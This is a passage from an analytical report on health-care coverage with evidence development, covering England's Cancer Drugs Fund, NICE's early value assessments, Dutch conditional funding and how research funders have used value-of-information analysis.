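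The two apparent successes, both cancer drugs, took a special route. They entered the scheme because the HTA body had no method for assessing drugs that target a genetic change regardless of where the cancer started, and they left once it had developed one. Their final assessments relied mostly on international data. No medicine had yet gone through the regular scheme and reached reassessment, so Versteeg and colleagues could not say whether the new evidence would be good enough.

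Four other manufacturers turned down invitations to apply. One company said that collecting data on Dutch patients was not worth the time and money, and that companies would rather wait for studies the European regulator already required. A small country that insists on a strict contract cannot make a global manufacturer sign it. If a large international study will answer the question anyway, waiting for it may be a better use of money.

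### NICE's early-use assessments

NICE applied a similar idea to medical devices and digital products in 2022, at first calling it "early value assessment". A product can qualify if it might meet an important NHS need but has little evidence. Typical examples are online therapy for depression and software that helps read X-rays. The assessment takes about six months, after which NICE can recommend that the NHS use the product while the company collects more data.

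NICE (2025) sets out the current rules in its manual for these products. Before the committee meets, NICE checks whether research could settle the main uncertainties within three years. The company has to arrange the research and its funding. NICE checks after six months whether the work has begun, asks for a progress report after a year, and then checks progress every year. It can withdraw the recommendation if the company does not take part or if the planned data will not answer the essential questions. If the company completes the research, NICE assesses the product again for routine use.

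By May 2025 NICE had published 21 of these assessments, and 19 had led to a recommendation for more evidence. Data collection was not yet complete for any of the products. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE’s early value assessment*, expected the first reassessments in 2026. They work for a university group that carries out assessments for NICE, and they worry that the programme will repeat the failures of earlier agreements on medicines. The programme has no agreed standards for data quality, and companies face no clear penalty for poor data except a greater risk of rejection later.

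Funding is another weakness. The NHS does not have to buy the products, and the only round of dedicated public research funding supported seven projects. A small company may therefore have to pay for a study before it has much sales income, and a product that few hospitals use will generate little data.

Some of the assessments had very little evidence to draw on. In one on digital therapy for depression, the assessors could estimate cost-effectiveness for only three of seven products. Lovell and colleagues think quick assessments can identify clearly promising or clearly poor products, but can't settle borderline cases. This is a serious limit because companies have a reason to charge as much as the buyer will accept, and a product priced that way is a borderline case.

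The NHS may already have paid to train staff and connect a digital product to other systems before deciding to withdraw it, and removing it can cost more. NICE has no guidance on estimating these irrecoverable costs. Lovell and colleagues suggest checking whether the planned research is worthwhile with a value-of-information analysis that includes the cost of reversing the decision, but NICE does not require one.

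### Spotting a failing scheme early

Several of these problems were visible long before the final results. In the multiple sclerosis scheme, data collected by January 2006 showed that 913 patients had improved on average since joining and 1,195 had got worse. The Ontario records did not allow for improvement, so they could not provide a fair comparison. Running the full analysis on the first year's data would probably have exposed the mismatch years before anyone had to set a price.

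A payer can do an even earlier test with invented data. It can ask the analysts to write the final report for a good, a bad and an unclear result. The payer then says what it would decide in each case. If all three reports lead to the same decision, or if reasonable changes in method turn a good result into a bad one, the study needs a different design.

Delays also have early warning signs. In the multiple sclerosis study, 12% of yearly reviews were missing for patients who had been enrolled for at least one year, and 28% for those enrolled for at least three. Some of these records may have arrived late, but a gap that grows each year is a warning. For a new study, the signs are a missing protocol, hospitals that have not agreed to take part, or slow recruitment.

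The hardest problem to fix is a payer that cannot withdraw coverage. If the NHS could withdraw after the trial, AWR for the invented drug was worth £86.2 million over ten years, compared with £51.6 million for outright approval. If the NHS pays for the trial but keeps buying the drug at the same price whatever the result, the value of AWR falls to £41.6 million, which is worse than outright approval by the £10 million cost of the trial.

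The Dutch experience with ataluren shows that ending conditional coverage can be slow even when the evidence is unfavourable. The European regulator's scientific committee first advised against the drug in September 2023, and the Dutch scheme stopped accepting new patients. Existing patients continued until the drug lost its licence in March 2025, partly because the results for the Dutch group were still in dispute. The regulator's decision closed the scheme, so the case does not show whether the Dutch authorities could have stopped covering a drug that was still on sale.

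Versteeg and colleagues cite research on earlier Dutch attempts to stop funding treatments, which found that attempts were more likely to succeed when doctors and patient groups supported them, when the effect on patients could be softened, and when the people involved had no financial interest in continued funding. A payer can check all of these before it signs an agreement. If patients have no alternative treatment, or nobody has the authority to end the funding, the payer should treat the approval as permanent when it calculates the drug's value.

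### The case for paying early

Defenders of these schemes point out that waiting also harms people. Lovell and colleagues explain that if a payer waits for firm evidence, the manufacturer carries most of the financial risk, but patients miss out on a treatment that may turn out to be good. Early funding moves the risk to the health system and to other patients whose care the money would have paid for. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, access to the hypothetical drug during its trial produces an overall gain, but at £25,000 it would produce a loss of about £7 million.

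Schemes can also produce research useful to people other than the payer. Janda and colleagues counted 556 publications from Medicare's approved studies, and clinical guidelines cited more than a quarter of those from trials and over 40% of those from registries. This is a better record than the number of final coverage decisions suggests. But over 80% of the publications were about heart treatments, and more than half of the studies had produced no publications. Janda and colleagues also could not tell how much of the research would have happened anyway.

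The case for the multiple sclerosis scheme is stronger, because it followed thousands of people for longer than any of the original trials. Palace and colleagues argue that randomised trials could not have measured disability over such a long period. The loss of benefit over time also raised the new question of whether some patients could stop treatment. Stopping might save money and spare them years of injections.

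Lower prices are the weakest argument in the scheme's defence. A payer can negotiate a discount without a study, and the clearest price cuts for the multiple sclerosis drugs came after NICE provisionally refused to recommend them at their existing prices. The scheme's evidence helped NICE decide what the drugs were worth, but the threat of refusal gave the companies a reason to charge less.

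## England's Cancer Drugs Fund before and after 2016

Until 2016, England's Cancer Drugs Fund paid for drugs that NICE had refused or not yet appraised, with no working system for collecting evidence and no clear rule for when to stop paying. NICE and NHS England, which pays for specialised treatments, then rebuilt the fund as a form of approval with research (AWR). NICE now chooses which drugs enter, companies agree to provide more data, and NICE reappraises each drug when the data collection ends.

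### The first fund

In July 2010 a government adviser reported that the UK used new cancer drugs at about 45% of the average rate in 13 similar countries. Charities were campaigning for better access, and the media regularly covered individual patients' cases. NICE recommended 46% of the cancer drug uses it appraised between 2007 and 2014, compared with 81% for other drugs.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) describes the fund as a stopgap. The government set it up in October 2010 and meant to replace it in 2014 with a new system for pricing medicines. Ministers never introduced that system, so they extended the fund to March 2016, and spending rose every year:

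| | 2010–11 (half year) | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £50m | £200m | £200m | £200m | £280m | £340m |
| Spending | £38m | £108m | £175m | £231m | £416m | £466m |

By 2014–15 the fund was supporting almost one in five patients who started a new chemotherapy treatment, at an average cost of £16,700 each. More than half of the rise in spending over the previous two years came from a higher cost per patient, and the rest from treating more people.

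The fund also weakened NICE's position in price negotiations. About half of the patients it supported between April 2013 and March 2015 received drugs that NICE had appraised but not recommended. A manufacturer could therefore refuse to lower its price, fail NICE's appraisal and still sell to the NHS. In *Cancer Drugs Fund* (2016), a paper for its board, NHS England acknowledged that the arrangement had led to "potentially inflated drug prices for sometimes limited efficacy". From the beginning, officials could remove drugs to control costs, but they did not do so until March 2015.

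Almost nobody recorded whether the fund's patients benefited. The Department of Health recognised in 2010 that it would need outcome data, but hospitals did not have to submit any to the national chemotherapy dataset until April 2014. In 2014–15 only 7% of the records included a summary of the outcome, and the dataset did not show which treatments the fund had paid for. Wired-Gov's *Reform of cancer drugs fund must consider benefits to patients* (2016) reports that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee called it "unacceptable" that the government still could not assess the benefit to about 80,000 patients.

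The fund spent about £1.43 billion up to the end of 2015–16. The National Audit Office counted £968 million up to March 2015, and spending in 2015–16 was £466 million. Critics often say that the fund spent £1.27 billion without collecting this evidence, but that figure was its lifetime budget.

### How much the first fund's drugs helped

Without outcome data, researchers had to judge the drugs from their original trials. *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the 29 drugs on the fund's list in January 2015, which doctors could prescribe for 47 uses. Trials had shown a statistically significant gain in survival for 18 of these uses, with a median gain of 3.1 months.

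The researchers also applied two scales that cancer specialists use to judge whether a drug's benefit is meaningful. Of the 47 uses, 23 met the American Society of Clinical Oncology's standard and only nine met the European Society for Medical Oncology's. They concluded that the fund had "not delivered meaningful value to patients or society".

The 29 uses beyond the 18 counted may still have had a benefit. A trial can miss significance because it was small or ended early, and, as Claxton argued, significance is a poor test of whether to pay for a drug. But the fund looks like poor value on a cost-effectiveness test too. By NHS England's count, it had helped over 95,000 patients by 2016, at an average of about £15,000 each. At £30,000 per QALY, the drugs needed to add half a QALY per patient, or six months in full health, to make up for the care the money would have bought elsewhere. That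 is about twice the median survival gain among the uses with a proven benefit, even before adjusting for patients' poor health. The comparison is rough, because some drugs extended life by much more than the median and some replaced other treatments that also cost money.

NHS England later removed 24 of the 47 uses, and 18 of those removals were based on evidence that already existed when the fund began, as Aggarwal explained in the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients and society'* (2017). In those 18 cases, the government could have avoided the mistake without more evidence by using NICE's ordinary appraisal process.

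### The 2016 rules

NICE now appraises every new cancer drug. NHS England's *Appraisal and Funding of Cancer Drugs from July 2016* (2016) let NICE's committees choose between routine funding, refusal, and use within the fund. A committee can choose the fund if a drug has "plausible potential" to meet the normal standard for cost-effectiveness but the clinical evidence is too uncertain for routine funding.

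The company and NHS England then sign a managed access agreement, which covers data collection and a confidential price. The 2016 rules normally allowed two years for collecting the data. All patients who fit NICE's criteria can have the drug. NHS England had first proposed to pay only for as many patients as the evaluation needed, which would have made the scheme closer to "only in research" (OIR). In its consultation, 45 respondents questioned the idea, and the final rules did not include it.

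The budget was fixed at £340 million a year. If the fund overspends, every company it pays must repay a share of the excess, in proportion to the fund's spending on its drugs. If the overspend were £20 million, a company whose drugs accounted for a tenth of the fund's spending would repay £2 million. Companies cannot appeal, and their repayments have no upper limit.

The same budget pays for drugs that NICE has provisionally recommended for routine use, so that patients need not wait for the final guidance. The fund's totals include these patients, although their drugs are not being evaluated in the same way.

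If NICE refuses the drug at the final reappraisal, the NHS does not pay for new patients to receive it. Patients already taking it can continue for as long as their doctors think appropriate, at the company's expense. This makes the drug easier to withdraw, because no patient loses a treatment already under way and the NHS does not have to keep paying for it.

### Choosing drugs without value-of-information analysis

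NHS England and NICE did not use value-of-information analysis to choose which drugs entered the Fund. A committee had to judge whether more data could settle the uncertainty, but nobody had to calculate whether the data would be worth the cost of collecting them.

The entry test depends mainly on the favourable end of the evidence. According to NHS England's board paper, a drug should be able to fall within NICE's normal cost-effectiveness range if any reasonable uncertainty were resolved in its favour. At an extra cost of £9,000, the invented drug would cost £18,000 per QALY if its larger effect were real, so it would pass. It would still pass if the committee thought the larger effect was plausible but only 20% likely. EVPI would then be £1,200 per patient instead of £2,400. The test also does not account for how many people have the disease, which can determine whether a study is worth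 running.

The price rule required companies to offer a price at which even the highest plausible estimate of cost per QALY fell below the threshold that applied at the time, or below £50,000 for some drugs given near the end of life. If the committee considered both effects of the invented drug plausible, the manufacturer would have to cut the drug's extra cost from £9,000 to £3,000. As shown earlier, a discount of that size reduces EVPI to zero.

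Collecting data could still be useful because the company can propose a new price when the drug leaves the fund. After a favourable result from the smaller trial described earlier, the hypothetical drug would be worth up to about £13,450 more than the existing treatment, compared with about £4,900 after an unfavourable one. The trial would help the NHS decide how much to pay, but NICE could reasonably approve the drug after either result if the price stayed at £3,000.

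### What happened to the drugs that entered

NHS England reports that companies had signed 60 managed access agreements by December 2024, and that 39 of these had ended:

| Position in December 2024 | Agreements |
|---|---|
| NICE recommended the drug for routine use | 34 |
| NICE refused it | 2 |
| Company did not submit complete evidence | 2 |
| Drug lost its licence before the review | 1 |
| Data collection finished, new guidance expected | 10 |
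| Data collection still under way | 11 |

NICE therefore recommended 87% of the drugs that left the fund. Among the 36 on which NICE reached a decision, the figure is 94%. In *Cancer: Medical Treatments*, a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, the health minister Gillian Merron gave a figure of 96% for all medicines reappraised after managed access. The 87% figure is a better measure of how the drugs turned out, because a company that expects a refusal can stop taking part.

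Even the 87% figure may change as NICE decides the slower cases. It would fall to 69% if NICE refused all ten drugs that were waiting for new guidance in December 2024. NICE is unlikely to refuse them all, but drugs with disappointing or delayed results may take longer to reach a decision, as happened with its earlier research recommendations.

Refusals have become rarer. *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* (Kang and Cairns, 2022) covers the first 24 reappraisals, completed by August 2022. NICE recommended 21 of the drugs and refused two, and one company dropped out. NHS England's total for December 2024 also includes only two refusals, so NICE apparently refused no others in between.

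Drugs usually stayed in the fund for longer than planned. Kang and Cairns found an average gap of almost three years between NICE's first and second final decisions. In *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund* (2022), Simmons, Lilley and Lee put the average stay at 2.7 years, compared with a planned data collection period of 1.8 years. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) supported their research. Most drugs were waiting for the next analysis of a trial that had begun before they entered the fund, and the reappraisal took more time.

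### Trial follow-up and NHS records

NHS England expected to rely heavily on routine hospital records. Hospitals must record cancer drug treatments in the Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy (SACT) dataset, and under the 2016 rules they could lose payment for a drug if its records were incomplete. This solved part of the first fund's problem, because officials could now follow patients whose treatment the fund paid for.

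Macdonald and Goldacre, in *Does The Reformed Cancer Drug Fund Generate Evidence On Effectiveness?* (2020), checked the public documents for drugs that had entered the fund by August 2018. All 19 data collection agreements listed survival as uncertain because the trials had not run long enough, and all included plans to use SACT data. But SACT was the main source of evidence in only six.

Researchers could not find a protocol for any of the 19 planned SACT studies. In response to freedom of information requests, officials said that analysts would write the methods after collecting the data and publish them with NICE's new decision. This makes the results less trustworthy, since analysts who have seen the data can choose methods that favour a particular answer. In one of the two reappraisals completed by then, for the lung cancer drug pembrolizumab, NICE's documents did not mention the planned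 SACT analysis.

Longer follow-up of the trials provided most of the useful evidence. In the 24 reappraisals that Kang and Cairns studied, SACT data mainly supported the trial results or helped to estimate how long patients stayed on treatment. The usual question was how much longer patients lived with the new drug than with the old one, which SACT reports normally could not answer because they had no comparison group.

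Records were more useful when the question concerned only the treated patients. For brentuximab vedotin, a drug for Hodgkin lymphoma, NICE wanted to know how many patients could go on to have a stem cell transplant. Observational data helped answer this, and NICE issued its new decision after only 12 months.

SACT was the main evidence in two other reappraisals, of ibrutinib and venetoclax for blood cancers. The dataset does not normally record when a cancer gets worse, so the analysts used time on treatment as a substitute, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*. The ibrutinib reappraisal ended in one of the fund's two refusals.

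NICE has since found that committees may have missed important information by making so little use of the records. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports on 11 past appraisals in which analysts put SACT results into the economic models. Patients in ordinary NHS care often died sooner than trial patients, and many stopped treatment earlier.

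The effect on cost per QALY varied, because shorter treatment saves money while shorter survival reduces the benefit. The ICER rose by at least 20% in five cases, almost tripling in one of them, and changed by less than 5% in four. It fell by 22% for tisagenlecleucel, the leukaemia treatment discussed earlier. The analysts judged that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 appraisals.

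These estimates assume that a drug gives NHS patients the same relative benefit as trial patients. If older or sicker patients respond less well, the true ICERs could be higher still. Claire and colleagues recommend that companies routinely include a SACT-based scenario at reappraisal, or explain why they have not, which would cost little because the NHS already collects the data.

### Fewer entries and a second fund

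The number of drugs entering the fund has declined since a peak between 2017 and 2019, according to *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by NICE staff of cancer appraisals from 2016 to 2024. The evidence did not improve over this period. Immature survival data remained the most common uncertainty, followed by a lack of relevant comparators, and the average number of uncertainties per appraisal rose slightly after NICE changed its methods in 2022.

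Paul and colleagues link the decline to more flexible price deals, which give companies another way to get a drug approved. This may be sensible, since a large enough discount can mean that more research isn't worth its cost. But the NHS may never find out how well a drug works if the company no longer has to provide more data.

The fund now spends much less than its limit. It spent £86.8 million between April and September 2024, a rate that would use about half of its £340 million budget over a full year. It still accepts new drugs. NHS England's *National CDF List* includes a managed access entry from May 2026 for amivantamab, given with chemotherapy for a genetic type of lung cancer.

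In June 2022 NHS England opened the Innovative Medicines Fund, which offers the same kind of temporary access to medicines for other diseases. This partly answered the complaint that cancer patients were getting special treatment, but the fund has used little of its separate budget of £340 million a year. It spent £2 million in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, Merron told Parliament in *Innovative Medicines Fund* (2026). Spending for 2025–26 had reached £18 million by early March 2026, a few weeks before the financial year ended, or about 5% of the budget. There are too few results to show whether managed access works better or worse outside cancer.

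### Two explanations for the high approval rate

One explanation for the approval rate is that NICE chose good drugs. Simmons and colleagues compared the models' predictions for 13 of them when they entered and left the fund. The models predicted that patients would live longer than with the existing treatment, by an average of 1.30 years at entry and 1.46 years at exit. The ABPI cites this research to argue that NICE's committees may have relied on the fund too much and could approve more drugs the first time.

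The industry has an interest in that conclusion, and the averages make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The predicted benefit rose for seven drugs, by up to 1.19 years, and fell for six, by up to 0.45 years. Eleven of the 13 drugs were immunotherapies, which may not be typical. The predictions at exit, like those at entry, came from models, often with only a little more trial data, so similar figures do not prove that either prediction was right.

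The other explanation is that NICE finds it hard to withdraw a drug once patients and doctors are using it. NHS England's board paper had warned that ineffective treatments could "become difficult to withdraw". Simmons and colleagues found that NICE still described substantial uncertainty or limited new data in 63% of reappraisals. For example, it recommended nivolumab for patients who had had surgery for melanoma, although the committee was still uncertain how much longer the drug helped them live. Kang and Cairns also found limited success in reducing the doubts that had kept drugs out of routine use.

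Simmons and colleagues followed 16 drugs through a second appraisal, and 14 were recommended for everyone covered by the fund. Predicted benefit fell for six of the 16, so at least four drugs received a full recommendation despite a lower predicted benefit.

This evidence doesn't prove that the committees were reluctant to refuse drugs. A drug can lose some of its predicted benefit and still be worth its price, especially if the company offers a larger discount. NICE approves about 91% of the treatments it evaluates, so the approval rate for drugs leaving the fund is not unusual. Officials can also withdraw cancer drugs, as NHS England did when it removed about half of the first fund's list after money ran short.

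A high approval rate would be more informative if prices had stayed the same. The smaller trial of the invented drug has a 62% chance of a favourable result, so at fixed prices we would expect NICE to approve about 22 of 36 such drugs. It approved 34 of the 36 real ones. The real drugs may have been more likely than the invented one to get favourable results, the companies may have cut their prices, or the committees may have accepted weaker evidence than they would for a new drug. Because prices are confidential, it is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

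Drugs in a similar American scheme have failed more often. The US medicines regulator can license a cancer drug early on limited evidence and withdraw approval for that use later. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 179,000 Medicare patients received drugs through this route, 17% of them for a use that was later withdrawn. But the American regulator judges whether a drug works, so a company cannot save a failed drug by cutting its price. The English fund also admits drugs that already have a licence and have passed NICE's initial check. England's failure rate should therefore be lower, though it is hard to say by how much.

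If NICE chose well, the companies have a reasonable case for faster routine approval, unless the rare refusals prevent very large losses. But if NICE cannot withdraw drugs, faster approval would make the problem worse.

NICE and NHS England could test the two explanations by comparing each drug's price and ICER at entry and exit. They already hold this information, and could publish the results as totals to protect commercial secrets. If most drugs were clearly below the threshold at exit without a further price cut, that would suggest NICE had chosen well. If committees accepted higher ICERs or weaker evidence at exit than they did for new drugs, withdrawal was probably the problem.

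A second test would be to give a separate committee the evidence from past reappraisals, without the drugs' names or any sign that patients were already taking them, and have it apply the threshold and prices of the time. If it refused many more of the drugs than NICE did, the original committees were probably reluctant to withdraw drugs patients were already taking.

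## How far funders and agencies have used the method

NHS England and NICE chose drugs for the Cancer Drugs Fund without a value-of-information analysis, and most other funders and agencies don't use one either. Andronis (2015), in *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, found that funders did not formally use the method, or any similar calculation, to set their priorities. Some published accounts give a different impression. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities*, a 2015 paper about a lung drug, reports that the method "has gained popularity" with NICE and three large American research agencies.

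Conflicting claims about how much value-of-information analysis is used can both be true, because people count three different things as use. Analysts may publish an analysis that no funder asked for, a funder may run a pilot in which its committee sees the results while choosing research, or a committee may change its decision because of the results. There are many published analyses and a few pilots, but hardly any documented cases of a changed decision.

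### Analyses in British assessment reports

The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the main public funder of applied health research in England, pays for many of the assessments that NICE and other bodies rely on. Mohiuddin and colleagues searched the 512 reports it published between 2004 and 2013. Of these, 203 combined a systematic review with an economic model, so they already contained most of what a value-of-information analysis requires. Only 25 of the 203, or 12%, included one. The number of these analyses was growing more slowly than the number of reports.

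Only four of the 25 estimated EVSI. The other 21 calculated EVPI, with or without EVPPI, so they could not show that any particular study was worth its cost.

### The NHS research programme's pilot

The NHS Health Technology Assessment programme commissions research on questions that matter to the health service. Panels of experts and consumers rank the suggested topics, usually using a "vignette", a short summary of the clinical problem and the existing evidence. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) describes how the programme let a York team add value-of-information results to three topics in its 2002–03 rounds: screening for macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age; chest physiotherapy for asthma and chronic lung disease; and long-term antibiotics for children who keep getting urinary infections.

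The antibiotics analysis shows what a panel could learn from the method. Long-term treatment was good value for all eight groups of children, so there was little reason for another trial comparing it with treating each infection as it occurred. It was uncertain which of three antibiotics to use. Over ten years, at £30,000 per QALY, perfect information was worth £4.6 million in total. Almost half of that value came from three-year-old girls without reflux, a condition in which urine flows back towards the kidneys. For three-year-old boys with reflux, perfect information was worth only about £23,000. The existing trials covered up to six months of treatment, but evidence on the following two and a half years was worth about three times as much as more evidence on those six months. The analysis therefore supported a longer trial that compared the antibiotics directly, mainly in girls.

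Eight of the 21 panel members who returned questionnaires gave the method four or five out of five for how helpful it could be in future decisions. Panel members were less impressed by its contribution so far. On the panel that considered screening, six of the ten members gave the model the lowest possible score for its contribution to their decision, and nobody gave it more than three.

Yet this was the panel whose decision changed. Senior staff at the programme's coordinating centre said the analysis had contributed to the change, but perhaps through the careful re-examination of the research question rather than through the model or its results. The panel's scores support that explanation. Defining a question clearly enough to model it may be useful even if nobody looks at the EVPI, although a funder could get the same benefit more cheaply by writing better vignettes.

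The programme did not adopt the method for all its topics. Each analysis took about six weeks of a researcher's time, and the programme produced 45 vignettes a year, so analysing every topic would have required about six people working full-time. Claxton and colleagues proposed analysing only a selection. About ten years later, the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* reported that its researchers were working with NIHR's coordinating centre to apply the methods to every topic the centre considered. This was a plan, and Andronis found no formal use of the methods in 2015.

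NIHR stayed interested in the method and supplied six past proposals for Glynn's 2019 thesis, *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, which developed rapid methods and a free online tool. Working with past proposals can show whether analysts could produce results in time, but it cannot change which proposals were funded. In 2020, *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, an editorial on the ISPOR guides, reported that research funders still did not routinely use quantitative methods.

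### NICE's six past appraisals

NICE often recommends further research when it issues guidance, and in 2004 it wanted to know which recommendations deserved priority. In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) applied the method to six topics from past NICE appraisals. The teams that had built the original models produced the results, which were ready about five weeks after NICE approved the project.

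The population EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for a new way of preparing cervical screening samples to about £860 million for clopidogrel and a rival drug in people who had had a stroke. NICE had recommended more research on the cervical test, but the analysis suggested that this was not a priority. It did suggest commissioning a study of the stroke drugs.

The pilot also changed which research looked useful. Perfect information about influenza drugs was worth £66.7 million, and two-thirds of that came from learning how much influenza reduces quality of life. Further trials of how well zanamivir relieved symptoms had no value, and trials of two other drugs were worth less than £0.5 million each. A questionnaire study might therefore have been a much better investment than another drug trial.

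NICE could not easily act on any of this. Its research committee had no money for studies and could only promote its priorities to funders such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust. Those funders were less familiar with the method and judged trials by the conventional statistics that Claxton had called irrelevant. The committee also had to compare research ideas from NICE's other programmes, which did not produce the models the method requires. Because NICE did not apply a single fixed cost-effectiveness threshold, EVPI figures from different appraisals were not strictly comparable.

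Claxton and colleagues suggested that NICE could either include the analysis in each appraisal, so that the committee saw it while deciding on the treatment, or commission it afterwards for selected research recommendations. According to the University of York, NICE's methods guides of 2008 and 2013 both recommended value-of-information analysis. York was writing for a national assessment of the impact of university research, so it had a reason to present its influence favourably. Yet even its account cites guides and briefing papers, not a treatment or study on which NICE decided differently because of the analysis. NICE's current manual does not call for the analysis in its sections on uncertainty and committee recommendations.

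### Nine cancer trials in the United States

SWOG is a large American network that designs and runs cancer trials. Its executive committee scores proposals and sends the best to the National Cancer Institute, which makes the final funding decision. Between February 2015 and December 2016, Carlson, Kim and colleagues estimated the value of nine proposed trials, which they reported in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018). To meet the committee's timetable, they used a very simple model in which patients are alive and yet to reach the trial's main endpoint, alive and past it, or dead.

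Committee members gave each proposal a score from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimate, and scored it again:

| Proposed trial | Estimated value | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast (276 patients) | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Bladder | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic | $0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60 patients) | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 |
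| Breast (1,000 patients) | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal (86 patients) | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102 patients) | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

After the committee saw the value estimates, the gastric trial fell from joint second to seventh and the bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The trial with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score beforehand, and its score did not change.

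It is also unclear how much the estimates affected the scores. Seven of the eight scores that changed got worse, including those of two trials with positive values, and the size of the estimate did not predict the size of the change. Committee members may simply have been stricter the second time. The pilot cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group that scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates.

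Six of the nine moved in the direction the estimate suggested, though five of those six moved down. An ordinary EVSI cannot be negative, because a payer can always ignore a trial's result. The SWOG estimates could be negative because the cost of the drugs under study was subtracted from the value of the health that the trial was expected to bring, at $150,000 per QALY, and many of the drugs were very expensive.

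The researchers who had proposed the trials objected that they were being penalized for prices they did not control. Carlson and colleagues responded with a version that left out treatment costs. This was fairer to a network whose job is to find out which treatments work, but it made every estimate positive, from $0.13 billion to $16.5 billion. The estimates could still help rank trials, but they could no longer show when a successful drug would cost more than it was worth. Others complained that rare cancers would always rank below common ones, so the analysts also reported the value per patient.

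At the end of the project, 12 committee members answered a survey. Five supported adding the analysis to the normal review, five were neutral and two were against. Carlson and colleagues do not report that SWOG kept using the analysis afterwards.

### The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a federally funded body that supports research comparing treatments, paid for the SWOG pilot. PCORI had already commissioned a paper from Claxton on how it could use value-of-information analysis in its own spending decisions, and he presented the work at a PCORI workshop in December 2012. The University of York then reported that PCORI was using the principles of the method to help set priorities for $3.8 billion of research.

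Using the principles is much less demanding than doing the calculation. A committee applies them whenever it asks how many patients a question affects and whether an answer would change their treatment, even if nobody calculates an EVPI. York's account does not name any topic that moved up or down PCORI's list, but PCORI has remained interested in the method. *Developing the research roadmap together*, a 2026 report from PCORI and a group of childhood cancer surgeons, describes value-of-information analysis as a tool for choosing studies, alongside systematic reviews and consultation with patients.

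### The Dutch requirement

HTA agencies have also been slow to require the method. *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, compared Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway in 2024. Only the Netherlands required a value-of-information analysis when a company submitted a treatment for assessment.

The Dutch rule comes from the *Guideline for economic evaluations in healthcare*, which Zorginstituut Nederland, the national HTA body, published in January 2024. According to *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare*, companies must now base their main results on probabilistic analysis and add value-of-information analyses to show where more research could reduce the uncertainty. In the technical module, Knies and colleagues tell analysts to quantify the risk of a wrong decision using EVPI and EVPPI,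 and then to scale that figure up to the population.

The requirement does not apply to drugs that need no full economic evaluation. Zorginstituut Nederland expects one for a medicine used outside hospital if its total cost will reach €10 million a year within three years of launch, or if the total will be between €1 million and €10 million and each patient's treatment costs at least €50,000 a year. Below these limits, a company can ask for an exemption. If the invented drug cost €10,000 per patient per year, a country with 5,000 patients would spend €50 million a year, and the company would have to submit the analysis. With 500 patients, the total would be €5 million, and the company could ask for an exemption. Saving effort in the smaller case is sensible because the population EVPI would also be only a tenth as large.

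Requiring companies to submit the analysis does not guarantee that it is any good. A company that wants its drug approved has a reason to understate the uncertainty, which would lower the EVPI. The rule therefore depends on reviewers who are willing to challenge the company's probabilities. The requirement also does not show that anyone acts on the result. A fair evaluation of the Dutch rule would count how often a high EVPI led to a request for research, a lower price or a refusal, and assess whether the decision would have been different without the EVPI. The Netherlands can at least consider a promising drug with a high EVPI for its conditional funding scheme, because the same HTA body assesses candidates for that scheme.

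### What gets in the way

Most explanations for the low use of the method come from surveys or from the people who developed it. For *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues instead followed an assessment as it happened. The assessment considered whether the Dutch breast screening programme should replace standard digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. They attended the steering committee's meetings, met the analysts regularly, and then checked their list of barriers in a workshop with patients, clinicians, policy advisers, regulators, researchers and industry representatives.

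Some of the barriers concerned the method itself, but others arose earlier, in deciding what the assessment was for, building the economic model and dealing with uncertainty in general. The NHS research programme had also run into problems at this earlier stage. Different people wrote its vignettes and built its models, largely independently, and they often took different views of the same topic. A panel cannot use an EVPI calculated for a slightly different question from the one it is considering.

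The NICE pilot found that many assessment teams lacked the skills to produce a good probabilistic analysis, let alone an EVPI. Training has helped only partly. York's three-day course had taught almost 1,000 people by about 2013, but committees also need members who can question the results. When Australian researchers designed a tool for ranking research proposals, they left value of information out of the main exercise. *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research* explains that robust estimates need technical expertise and that few people know the concepts. The researchers also worried about counting the same benefit twice, because the tool already scored each proposal's significance.

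An analysis takes six weeks per topic, which is a lot for a programme with 45 topics, but it costs little compared with a bad trial. The NHS programme's pilot cost £30,000 and produced four models, at £7,500 each. At that price, an analysis would pay for itself if it had a 1% chance of stopping a worthless £1 million trial. The shortage of people who can do the work better explains the method's limited use than its cost does.

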